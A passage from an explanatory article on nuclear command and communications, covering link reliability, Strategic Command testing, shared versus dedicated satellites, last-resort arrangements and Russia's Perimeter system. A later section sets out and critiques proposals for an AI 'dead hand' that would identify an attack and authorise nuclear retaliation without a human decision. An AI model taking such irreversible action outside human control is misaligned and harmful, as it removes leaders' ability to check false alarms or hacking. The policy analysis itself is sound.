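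A few strong links can be as reliable as many weak ones. If two independent links each have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 0.99, compared with 0.969 for five links at 50 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk of losing every link at once, the figures are 0.891 and 0.872. But an enemy can concentrate its attack on a short list of links, and the list is of little use if those links depend on something not on it. A hardened VLF transmitter that gets its orders from an ordinary office computer is no more survivable than the computer. Engineers can look for such gaps by switching off everything not on the list during an exercise and checking whether the order still arrives.

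The thin line also needs variety. In July 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who was responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, as saying that NC3 "isn't one radio that you can just mass produce". The Cold War version included the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which, according to Cortino and Murphy, would have broadcast launch codes from a missile in flight. The system didn't need cables, satellites or an aircraft crew, but it still depended on someone to launch the missile.

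### How Strategic Command measures reliability

The fullest public account of how the Pentagon tests all this is U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (SI 526-01), an instruction from June 2020. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a copy through a freedom-of-information request, although most of the document remains classified. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, by the institute's director (Hayes, 2026), sets out what the released parts require and criticises the method.

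The instruction defines "command and control procedures reliability" as the chance that crews receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The measure covers everything from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and unlocking. Each military service chooses how to calculate the figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval.

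Some of the evidence comes from missile test flights, which should begin with a practice launch message "if feasible". Twice a year the Air Force runs Simulated Electronic Launch Minuteman tests, in which crews go through the launch procedure, including turning the keys, but stop just before a missile would fire. In exercises called Giant Ball, E-6B crews check their radio contact with the missile sites. The services grade the past year's results by colour, with green for a connection rate of 99 per cent and red for anything below 96 per cent. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) is written to be consistent with SI 526-01, so the approach was still in use three years later.

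Strategic Command uses the reliability figure to find faults and trends but leaves it out when calculating the probability that a weapon arrives, which Hayes considers a serious gap. If a missile is 90 per cent reliable and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving and carrying out a valid order, the combined figure is 76.5 per cent. That figure is right on average but, as with the 100 missiles that depended on a single link, it doesn't show whether a few crews would miss the order or all of them would.

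Yearly averages also hide shared failures. If the Air Force had averaged contact with all 450 missiles over 2010, the Wyoming outage would have lowered the average by about a thousandth of one per cent, and the grade would have stayed green.

Hayes has several other objections. The services use different methods, so their results are hard to compare. The instruction does not explain how a poor radio grade should change the estimate for the crews. Test results may also go out of date as engineers replace satellites and software, and there are no measures for cyberattacks or for errors by AI programs. Outsiders cannot know how many full tests the services run, because the number is secret. The number matters because it takes 299 tests in a row without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is at least 99 per cent reliable.

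Commanders have instead drawn reassurance from experience. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2019 that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months, though he admitted that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well. His record is some reassurance about ordinary days, but less than it sounds, because a system that failed completely once a year on average would still have about a one in ten chance of getting through 27 months without a failure. The record also doesn't show how the system would perform under attack, since no attack occurred in that period.

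That last problem may have no solution. Hayes returns to Ashton Carter's 1987 argument that engineers can test a weapon repeatedly, but an estimate of wartime connectivity depends on so many assumptions about damage, radio conditions and jamming that a single probability means little. Connectivity also changes over time, as aircraft move out of range, batteries run down and crews repair some links.

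Carter's argument is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Strategic Command leaves command reliability out of its main calculation. If nobody can estimate the wartime figure, including it would make the result look more precise than it is. It would be better to report the peacetime figure separately and list the known shared dependencies beside it. Hayes also fears that the existing numbers could give a president an illusion of control and encourage a decision to act, but he offers no evidence that a president has ever seen them.

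### How survivable is the whole system?

Specialists disagree about how much of this system would survive an attack. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that much of the literature treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, and that weaknesses in command and control undermine that belief. His examples include a 2010 article by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

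Acton (2018) himself later called American command and warning capabilities "surprisingly fragile" in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, pointing out that the country relied on four communications satellites and a few backups. He agreed with the Trump administration that the problem was real, but thought threatening to use nuclear weapons was the wrong response. There are now six AEHF satellites, which helps against the loss of one or two, but they are still the same kind of satellite in the same kind of orbit.

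*NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) links rising threats to command systems around the world with a greater risk of instability in a crisis. In *Report Release Webinar* (2026), Mahnken, Edelman and colleagues discuss a study that warns of "a growing threat of nuclear decapitation" as Russia and China cooperate more closely. In *Emerging Technologies and Challenges to Nuclear Stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect new technology to make submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, but also to offer sturdier communications and better ways to deceive an attacker.

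Much of the disagreement depends on which function has to survive. Getting one short order to some of the submarines at sea is a modest task, and VLF stations, aircraft and satellites offer quite different ways to do it. Keeping the president in two-way contact with all the forces for days is far harder, because it relies on a few large aircraft, their tankers and airfields, and a handful of satellites. The public evidence supports reasonable confidence that the short order would get through, but much less confidence that two-way contact would last.

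An attacker hoping to escape retaliation would also need much better odds than those in the examples above. A 10 per cent chance of cutting every link leaves a 90 per cent chance that at least one force gets its order, which should deter almost anyone. But the 10 per cent can rise, because an attacker can keep looking for weak points, as Wohlstetter warned. The defender may not learn that the shared risk has risen until the links fail together.

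## Dedicated networks or networks shared with other users

Most American nuclear links also carry everyday military traffic, so an enemy in a conventional war may want to cut them for reasons that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A country can avoid this by building links that carry only nuclear orders, or it can save money by sharing links among its nuclear forces, conventional forces, allies and commercial operators.

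### AEHF's two jobs

The AEHF satellites are the clearest American example of a shared network. The Department of Defense's *AEHF December 2019 SAR*, an acquisition report, describes them as a means of controlling tactical and strategic forces in every conflict "up to and including general nuclear war". The U.S. Space Force lists nuclear operations among their uses, along with land, air and naval warfare, special operations and missile defence. Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are partners in the programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Advanced Extremely High Frequency Satellite System*.

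The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, associates the low data rates with strategic communications and the medium and high rates with tactical ones. One conventional user at the top rate of about 8.2 million bits per second sends as much data as 3,400 nuclear users at 2,400 bits per second. Nearly all the data passing through AEHF is therefore probably conventional. The nuclear share is tiny because nuclear messages are short. At the top rate, a 150-character launch order would take about a seventh of a millisecond to send.

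### What a country gains by sharing

Sharing satellites spreads their cost over many users and gives nuclear forces more satellites to use. A country that can afford six satellites can let its nuclear forces share all six with other users, or it can build two separate fleets of three and reserve one for nuclear forces.

Heavy everyday use also exposes faults. Suppose a software error affects one message in 10,000. On a dedicated link that carries ten test messages a day, operators would wait almost three years on average to see it. On a shared link that carries 10,000 a day, they would see it in about a day. But ordinary traffic exposes faults only in the functions it uses. It can't show whether the link would work during a nuclear attack, or whether the terminal in a missile launch centre would accept a real order.

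With a dedicated link, the operators control who connects and when the equipment changes, and nuclear orders never compete with other users' traffic for capacity. A shared link needs a rule that displaces other traffic when a launch order arrives, and that rule has to work even under the heaviest load the network has ever carried. The other main advantage of a dedicated link is that an attack on it is a much clearer sign that the attacker is targeting nuclear communications.

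### How a conventional attack could look like a nuclear one

*Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) gives the best-known warning about sharing. It describes nuclear command systems as "entangled" with conventional war because many of their parts serve both nuclear and conventional operations, and because non-nuclear weapons can increasingly destroy them. During the Cold War, an enemy generally needed nuclear weapons to attack these systems. Now it might use a cyberattack, an anti-satellite weapon or an accurate conventional missile.

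In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, a policy brief on the same argument, Acton (2018) imagines a conventional war in Europe in which American defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles. Those defences rely on the early-warning system to direct them to incoming missiles, so Russia attacks the system. But the United States also uses it to detect nuclear attacks, and Washington might conclude that Russia was about to launch a limited nuclear strike and wanted to prevent its interception.

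A president could also escalate without misreading the enemy's intentions. The United States plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by finding the enemy's mobile missiles and intercepting any missiles it fires. Both tasks depend on satellites and other sensors. If China began to destroy these sensors in a conventional war, the president might fear that the United States would no longer be able to limit the damage if the war turned nuclear.

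The same danger exists in reverse, because China's air-defence radars help protect both its nuclear and conventional forces. An American strike on them could look like the start of an attack on China's deterrent. Beijing might then disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, which Washington could mistake for preparation to fire. Acton thinks nuclear threats are more likely than nuclear use in such a crisis. The United States might also respond with conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China, which would widen the war.

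New weapons could draw more of the warning system into conventional fighting. Acton points out in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that early-warning radars can barely detect long-range hypersonic gliders, so satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's warning satellites would also serve in conventional defence, and American commanders would have a new reason to attack those satellites.

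An example with invented numbers shows how sharing a network changes what an attack on it implies. Suppose that, at some point in a conventional war, there is a 2 per cent chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the bottom row of the table.

| | Shared satellite | Nuclear-only satellite |
|---|---|---|
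| Chance of an attack on it if the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of an attack on it if the enemy is not | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, after an attack on it | 4% | 45% |

After an attack on the satellite, a president who remembered that it was shared would have little reason to expect a nuclear strike, but a frightened president might treat it as a nuclear-only satellite. Acton's simplest remedy is therefore to teach officials and officers, before any war, that an enemy may have conventional reasons for such attacks. He also wants a senior Pentagon official to check war plans and purchases for this risk.

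The numbers also show a drawback of sharing that better training can't remove. If a nuclear strike really is coming, an attack on a shared satellite gives much less warning of it than an attack on a dedicated one.

### RAND's reply

In the RAND report *Unraveling Entanglement*, Snyder and Blanc (2023) call these concerns overstated and the risks manageable. They found that American nuclear command was never even substantially separate during the Cold War. The United States had a few dedicated systems, such as the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but also had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread among ordinary military units. Commanders expected to use any link that could reach those units. Snyder and Blanc found no sign that fear of accidental escalation had influenced which systems the government bought.

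They also doubt that complete separation is possible. A radar generally can't tell whether an incoming missile has a nuclear warhead, so the same radar has to warn of both nuclear and conventional attacks. Even if Washington declared that a network carried only nuclear orders, an adversary could not confirm it without continuous, intrusive inspections.

The history shows that sharing isn't new, but it doesn't refute Acton. His argument depends on how easily conventional weapons can now damage these systems, and Snyder and Blanc accept that this has changed since the Cold War. They also agree that dedicated systems give both sides more chances to signal resolve or restraint clearly.

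Their main answer is to have enough different systems that losing one matters little, and to tell leaders in advance how the network would degrade under attack. That should make a president less likely to panic. Yet they acknowledge that having many systems also gives an enemy less reason to hold back, because destroying any one would have smaller consequences. Whether the risks are manageable therefore depends on how well the Pentagon has prepared its leaders, which outsiders can't check. Air Force Global Strike Command commissioned the research, and the longer study behind it is not public.

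The two sides are closer on what to build than their language suggests. In his response to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, Acton also rejected complete separation, because of its cost and because some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. He proposed putting perhaps 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that serve other purposes. Each would be less capable than a large dedicated warning satellite, but an enemy would have to destroy many of them to blind the system. The United States did something similar for communications during the Cold War, with a system called AFSATCOM.

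### Separating the satellites

The United States has nevertheless begun to separate its nuclear and conventional military communications satellites. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, trace this to a series of Air Force decisions between 2017 and 2019. Evolved Strategic SATCOM will take over AEHF's nuclear role, while other satellites will serve conventional forces. The new nuclear satellites may still occasionally support conventional forces.

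Wilson and Rumbaugh conclude that the change resulted more from purchasing reforms and bureaucratic politics than from any strategy for preventing nuclear war. They note that its most vocal supporters also wanted more independence for the military's space forces. The president has to keep control of nuclear satellites, but can more easily leave purely conventional ones to military commanders.

Nobody knows whether separating nuclear from conventional satellites would make war in space safer. Wilson and Rumbaugh quote a 2021 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that gives both sides. An enemy that wants to avoid nuclear escalation could attack the conventional satellites and leave the nuclear ones alone. But for the same reason, it might attack the conventional satellites more readily. Separation would probably lead to more attacks on satellites,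 with less nuclear danger from each. It would achieve much less if the enemy couldn't tell the two kinds apart or didn't believe what the United States said about them.

It would also leave Acton's example largely unchanged, because that example concerns early warning. American warning satellites will still have to detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, whatever happens to the communications satellites.

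Satellites used only for nuclear command could be easier to protect by agreement. RSIS's *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* proposes that the major powers promise not to target satellites used for nuclear command. For AEHF, China would have to spare a network that American ships and aircraft would use in a war against it. China would give up less by promising to spare only nuclear-only satellites, but it would still have to trust Washington about what they carried.

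### Joint command and commercial networks

The Pentagon is separating some satellites, but it is also trying to connect NC3 more closely to its other systems. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is its plan to let sensors, commanders and weapons from every service, and from allies, exchange data quickly. The Congressional Research Service reports that defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems, and that the Pentagon wants to use commercial systems to improve NC3.

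One reason to connect NC3 to the joint network is that a conventional war could turn into a limited nuclear one. A regional commander would then need to know about nuclear explosions nearby, and the president would need to know how the conventional battle was going. Hays accepts that NC3 must fit in with the joint network, but insists that the Pentagon must not weaken nuclear surety (the safety, security and control of the weapons) to achieve this. The Atlantic Council warned in 2024 that the services were concentrating on their own versions of joint command and had not given NC3 the same attention.

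The risk depends largely on which way data flows. Sending warning data to conventional commanders is fairly safe if nothing can come back along the same path. Letting outside data into the systems that prepare and send launch orders is more dangerous, because an error or intrusion in the wider network could then reach those systems. The Pentagon could share much of its warning data without connecting the launch-order systems.

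The wider military network is also moving to larger numbers of smaller satellites. In June 2025 the Space Force was studying alternatives to its Transport Layer, a fleet of small satellites for tactical communications (Albon, 2025, *Space Force rethinking plans for proliferated satellite communications*). In August 2026 it awarded five companies contracts for a Space Data Network (Holmes, 2026, *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers*). These are general military networks, and a contract to build one does not make it suitable for carrying nuclear orders.

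Satellites in low orbits would still face the radiation danger that Starfish Prime revealed. According to an analysis that SpaceNews covered, one high-altitude explosion could raise peak radiation in parts of the Earth's radiation belts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and disable most unhardened low-orbit satellites within months. Snyder and Blanc suggest that an enemy losing a conventional war might be tempted to use a nuclear weapon to disable the unhardened networks that American forces depend on. If those networks also carried nuclear traffic, the same explosion would damage both conventional and nuclear communications.

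Western intelligence agencies assessed in November 2026 that Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite within weeks, according to the Lowy Institute's *Moscow's scorched-orbit option* (3 December 2026). The Space Force was already considering nuclear protection for its missile-tracking satellites in 2024 (Albon, *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*).

Commercial networks have a further weakness because the government using them does not own them. In 2022 SpaceX declined to extend its Starlink service to Crimea to support a Ukrainian attack. A government can reduce the risk of such a refusal by contract, but in a nuclear crisis it would still depend on the company's staff, software and ground stations.

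A commercial link can still be useful as an extra path. Encryption and authentication would protect an order there as on any other link, though the company could lose or delay it. The link therefore adds little risk on the "never" side of the always/never requirement, but planners can't count on it for "always".

### Nuclear certification

The American military must certify equipment before using it for a nuclear mission. The Air Force divides certification into two parts. Design certification establishes that the hardware and software meet nuclear safety and compatibility requirements. Operational certification establishes that a unit has the trained people, procedures and facilities to use them. When engineers change a certified item, they must determine whether the change affects its certification, and may have to repeat some tests.

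Certifying equipment before it is used works well for a radio that stays the same for twenty years, but badly for a network whose suppliers keep changing the software. If a review takes six months and the supplier releases an update every month, the version that passes is six updates old. The operators can either run that version, with any security flaws the updates would have fixed, or install a newer one that nobody has certified.

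In a mixed network, reviewers also have to consider how the components combine. Eight components that each exist in three versions can form 6,561 different systems. Most would probably behave alike, but reviewers have to find the ones that don't, and a commercial supplier may not tell them when a component has changed. Responsibility is also divided. The Atlantic Council found that three organisations buy military satellites and none of them concentrates on nuclear surety.

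The most practical approach is to certify as little of the network as possible. The Pentagon could keep the design of the terminals, encryption equipment and message format fixed, and treat everything between the terminals as an untrusted path that may fail at any time. Updates to that path would then need no nuclear review. This works only if other, fully certified links can deliver the order when the untrusted path fails.

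### France's separate programme

France keeps its nuclear links more separate, running them as a group of programmes within its deterrent, apart from the networks for its conventional forces. RAMSES is a hardened, meshed network that connects the country's leaders with the nuclear command centres and bases. TRANSOUM covers transmissions to the submarines. SYDEREC, whose name comes from the French for "last-resort system", is meant to carry an order if the normal networks have been destroyed.

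Separation is easier for France because its nuclear force is small. It has four ballistic missile submarines and a limited number of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft, and it closed its only missile silos in 1996. A few specialised links can reach the whole force. The United States would need many more to replace the shared networks its forces now use. Even so, France has to support specialist equipment for very few users, and its dedicated links carry less of the everyday traffic that exposes faults.

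Even the French system has some entanglement, because the Rafales also fly conventional missions. An enemy could bomb their airfields for conventional reasons and destroy part of the nuclear deterrent. But Peczeli and Bahney (2021) see threats to dual-purpose command systems as the main danger, more than nuclear and conventional forces sharing a location. If they are right, France has reduced the greater risk by separating its nuclear command systems from its conventional ones.

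## What happens if every link fails

If an attack silences every transmitter, the crews who still have weapons need to know what to do without new orders. A state can leave written orders, let commanders decide, keep an emergency transmitter for one last message, or build a machine that sends the order itself. All four options support the "always" half of the always/never requirement, but some weaken the "never" half much more than others.

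| Choice | How it helps "always" | What it costs "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Orders written in advance | Crews can retaliate after their leaders are dead | A crew may wrongly conclude that the government has gone |
| Authority delegated to commanders | Retaliation doesn't depend on one person | More people can start a nuclear war |
| Emergency transmitter | An order can get out after the usual links have failed | Little, if a leader still gives the order and crews still check it |
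| Automatic or partly automatic retaliation | The order goes out even if no leader survives to give it | A false reading or a software fault can cause a launch |

### Letters of last resort

Britain always keeps at least one of its four ballistic missile submarines at sea. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each submarine, and the letter stays in a safe on board. The commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government, including the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. Former officials and historians have described four possible instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

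The prime minister makes the choice, but the submarine commander has to judge when to open the letter, which is hard to do from under the sea. The checks reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4, which could go off the air for reasons other than an attack. The prime minister also writes the letter without knowing who might attack or why, and it may be years old when it is opened.

British submarine crews can fire without a code from ashore, but American crews need codes that arrive with the launch order. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) suggests that the United States "could even simply" send its own submarines out with such letters, but the letters would be useless unless the codes were also on board, where a rogue crew might get at them.

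### Successors and delegated authority

If the president dies, American law passes the office to the vice president, then to the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet secretaries in a fixed order. This adds very little risk of unauthorized use, because only one person at a time has authority. But staff would have to find out who was alive, reach the highest-ranking survivor and check that person's identity over a damaged network. Harvey lists officers who can pass on a president's order, but the president's death doesn't give them the power to issue one.

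Presidents have therefore also delegated authority. In the late 1950s Eisenhower allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no way to reach him. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, says that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. During the Cold War a general flew aboard each Looking Glass aircraft so that a senior commander would survive an attack on headquarters. The US government does not disclose whether any delegation remains in force.

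Each extra commander adds less protection than the one before. Suppose each has an even chance of surviving an attack, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis. With five commanders, the chance that none survives is 3 per cent, and the chance of a wrongful launch is about 5 in 10,000. With ten, the chance that none survives falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a wrongful launch doubles.

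### A transmitter on a missile

The Emergency Rocket Communications System could send a launch order after an attack had destroyed the radio stations. The US Air Force replaced the warheads on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with UHF transmitters. A crew would record the order and fire a missile, which would broadcast the recording during its flight of about half an hour.

Height gave it an enormous range. A transmitter at height h can reach receivers on the ground out to a distance d, where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres and the angle is in radians:

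d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

At an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, a missile has a line of sight to points about 3,400 kilometres away along the ground, roughly ten times as far as an aircraft at 9,000 metres. One missile could therefore transmit to silos and bombers across most of North America, but not to submerged submarines.

The crews who heard the broadcast still had to authenticate it and turn their keys, so the system added little risk of unauthorized use. But someone with authority had to be alive to give the order, and the launch would have looked to Soviet satellites like that of any other Minuteman. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

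### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union also put transmitters on missiles, but it allowed for the case in which no leader survived to give the order. Its system, Perimeter, entered service in January 1985, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes how the wider command system would work:

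1. Early-warning sensors detect an attack, and the leaders issue a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it enables the command centres to transmit a launch order.
2. The command centres wait for that order from the central command post.
3. If they lose contact with the leaders and have positive evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
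4. Command missiles fly across the country and broadcast it. Surviving silo missiles then launch without any action by their crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for explosions. Podvig stresses that the system is only one of many ways to deliver the launch order.

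The last step is automatic, so the argument is about whether a person still makes the decision in step three. There is fairly good evidence that a person did in the Soviet period. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command, said that people in a protected command post made the final decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) puts the number at three officers. Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention, which suggests that nobody had adopted it. Podvig knows of no document showing that the Soviet system ever ran automatically.

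Under the proposal that Belyakov backed, leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed near, and told the enemy they had done so. Podvig presumes that they would have switched it by issuing the preliminary command early, which would have removed one of the safeguards. Suppose a false preliminary command, a false detection of explosions and an accidental loss of contact each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a crisis. The chance of all three would be one in a billion, but if the preliminary command had already been given, the chance of the other two would be one in a million. The real chance may be higher, because one accidental nuclear explosion at a command post could cause both an explosion reading and a loss of contact.

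Russia's current practice is less clear. In September 2026 several news organisations published an investigation of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on millions of procurement records. Podvig agrees that Russia has recently upgraded the bunker, but says the system could not have been "reactivated" because it had never been switched off. Building records can show that the bunker has grown, but not how officers would use it.

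The best evidence for an automatic mode comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade and wrote that the system can now work in "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person makes the final decision in the automated mode, while nobody does in the automatic mode once leaders have switched it on and its conditions are met. His statement is good evidence that the capability exists, but it doesn't show that Russia plans to use it.

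Podvig thinks the distinction matters little in this bunker, because an officer told to turn a key when a red light comes on does little that a wire from the light to the lock would not do. He worries more about automation in assessing early warnings and issuing the preliminary command. Yet he also recounts a case from Yarynich's book in which human judgment helped. The missile forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error. Those officers were working in peacetime, however, and officers in a sealed bunker with dead telephone lines would have much less to check a signal against.

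According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich came to think it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

### China, India and Pakistan

States with smaller forces often guard against accidental or unauthorised use by storing warheads apart from missiles, which makes a surprise attack more dangerous because the weapons take longer to prepare. Arceneaux points out in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that every state must eventually hand control to the crews if it wants them to fire, so he classifies states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. He expects the choice to depend on whether a neighbour has stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how independent the military is.

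India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can delay handing over control of them. In 2003 its government gave a council chaired by the prime minister the power to authorise their use. It also announced that it had approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation, but did not name anyone in them. India long kept its warheads and missiles apart, but its newer missiles, which come in sealed canisters, may be able to carry warheads in peacetime, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 yearbook. A submarine on patrol also needs complete weapons on board, so India increasingly has to rely on codes and disciplined crews instead of separate storage.

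Pakistan has more reason to give field commanders control early. India has stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan has made no general promise against first use and has built the short-range Nasr missile for the battlefield. Indian troops could overrun a Nasr unit or cut it off before an order arrived. Pakistani officials say control remains central, under a National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of commander of the strategic forces, held by an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. This strengthens the army's position, but it isn't evidence that field commanders can launch on their own.

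China has traditionally kept most warheads in storage, under the tight control of the Communist Party's leaders, but it is now moving to forces that can launch faster. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says that Beijing has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing the ability to launch on warning. Launching on warning lets leaders respond before an attack cuts them off, so they have less need to delegate launch authority, but the decision then depends on accurate warning. Hayes and colleagues note that China is adding modern technology to a command system that is much simpler than the American one and has fewer old parts to work around.

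### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automatic retaliation in the United States is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). The two deterrence specialists propose that the country consider an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the forces to carry one out.

Lowther and McGiffin argue that warning times are shrinking, and they quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might allow only six minutes. A president who has never rehearsed the decision might choose badly in that time, or die before choosing. A choice made calmly in advance could be wiser, and an enemy who knew that retaliation didn't depend on the president's survival would gain less from decapitation. A British prime minister's letter rests on similar reasoning, except that a person decides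 when to act on it. They also list three alternatives: stronger second-strike forces, striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing missiles close enough to give adversaries equally little time. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI's failures are "numerous".

O'Brien replies that the threats are not as new as they seem. Hypersonic gliders are slower than ballistic missiles over long distances, so they would give leaders more time, and cruise missiles off the coast have threatened Washington for decades. He also argues that some submarines would survive any attack. He is right that the problem is old, but Harvey judged that the United States never adequately solved it. The surviving submarines would also still need an order.

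His objection about data is harder to answer. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and links during it. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but such a program always has the position of every stone. A system for nuclear retaliation would have to determine whether a missing signal meant an attack, a fault or a trick. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Tom Nichols of the Naval War College also warned of an accidental launch.

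In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) answered that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options. He mainly feared that both the peacetime network and the thin line might fail before the president could decide and send an order. He added that people also make mistakes, and that safety comes from layers of checks, which an AI system could also have.

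*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) set out the fullest version of the proposal five years later. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and record a preferred response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the recorded response that fit most closely. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary that it was on. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they didn't.

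This design is more careful, but it has three weaknesses. Algorithms trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as programmers working separately did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and there are no data from a real attack to correct them. If the algorithms disagree, a person has to decide in the few minutes that the system was supposed to save. Although Lowther and McGiffin write that their approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority, in automatic mode the system would identify the attack, select the response and authorise it.

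Their account also makes Perimeter look more automatic than it was. They describe a loss of contact as enough to trigger the launch, and leave out the need for evidence of explosions and the role of the officers in the bunker. Their most useful idea, that presidents could rehearse these decisions in peacetime, requires no automation.

### Automatic systems as a threat

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this makes automated threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In one version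 President Putin controlled the weapons, and in the other an AI system would launch them automatically.

In the first experiment in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), with 800 members of the public, automating the threat raised the average estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed about 1,060 more people and 117 members of Parliament, using wording that put less emphasis on the computer having the final say. The MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may simply have felt less sure of their estimates.

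The effects would probably be smaller in a real crisis. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain that the scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on without revealing its software, and would have an incentive to bluff. Even with that confirmation, more than 40 per cent of the public in the first experiment supported defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems because they could malfunction or be hacked, and because people might trust them too much.

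### Better links weaken the case

Fear of being cut off is a strong motive for giving up control. Jacquelyn Schneider has run war games in which players face an attack on their nuclear command system. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, some players gave launch authority to officers at missile sites. In many games, players who feared a total breakdown wanted to fully automate the launch. The games were short and their instructions vague, so these choices probably reflect impulse more than careful planning.

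Better communications should weaken that impulse. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of stopping every order from the president or a successor, an automatic system can raise the chance of retaliation by at most 10 percentage points. If sturdier links and a reliable succession cut that chance to 1 per cent, the system can add at most one point. But the danger of a false launch stays the same as long as the system is switched on.

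An automatic system also needs working links to the crews, which is why Perimeter has command missiles. Even if it can act in place of a dead president, it can't reach a crew whose receivers have failed. If every link has failed, crews can act only on orders or authority they already have. Much of the money for an automatic system would therefore have to be spent on survivable transmitters and receivers, which would be just as useful to a living president.

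Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend stronger second-strike forces, because states that fear decapitation will find automation especially tempting. But better communications would not remove the motive of a state that wanted an automatic system to coerce its opponents, as Russia does in their scenario.

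## AI in missile warning and in advice to leaders

An automatic retaliation system would have to determine whether an attack was real. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, computers in the American and Soviet warning systems reported missiles that did not exist, and each time people caught the mistake before anyone fired. Militaries could now use AI in these systems to sort signals from satellites and radars, and staff could use it to prepare advice for leaders.

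### Three false alarms

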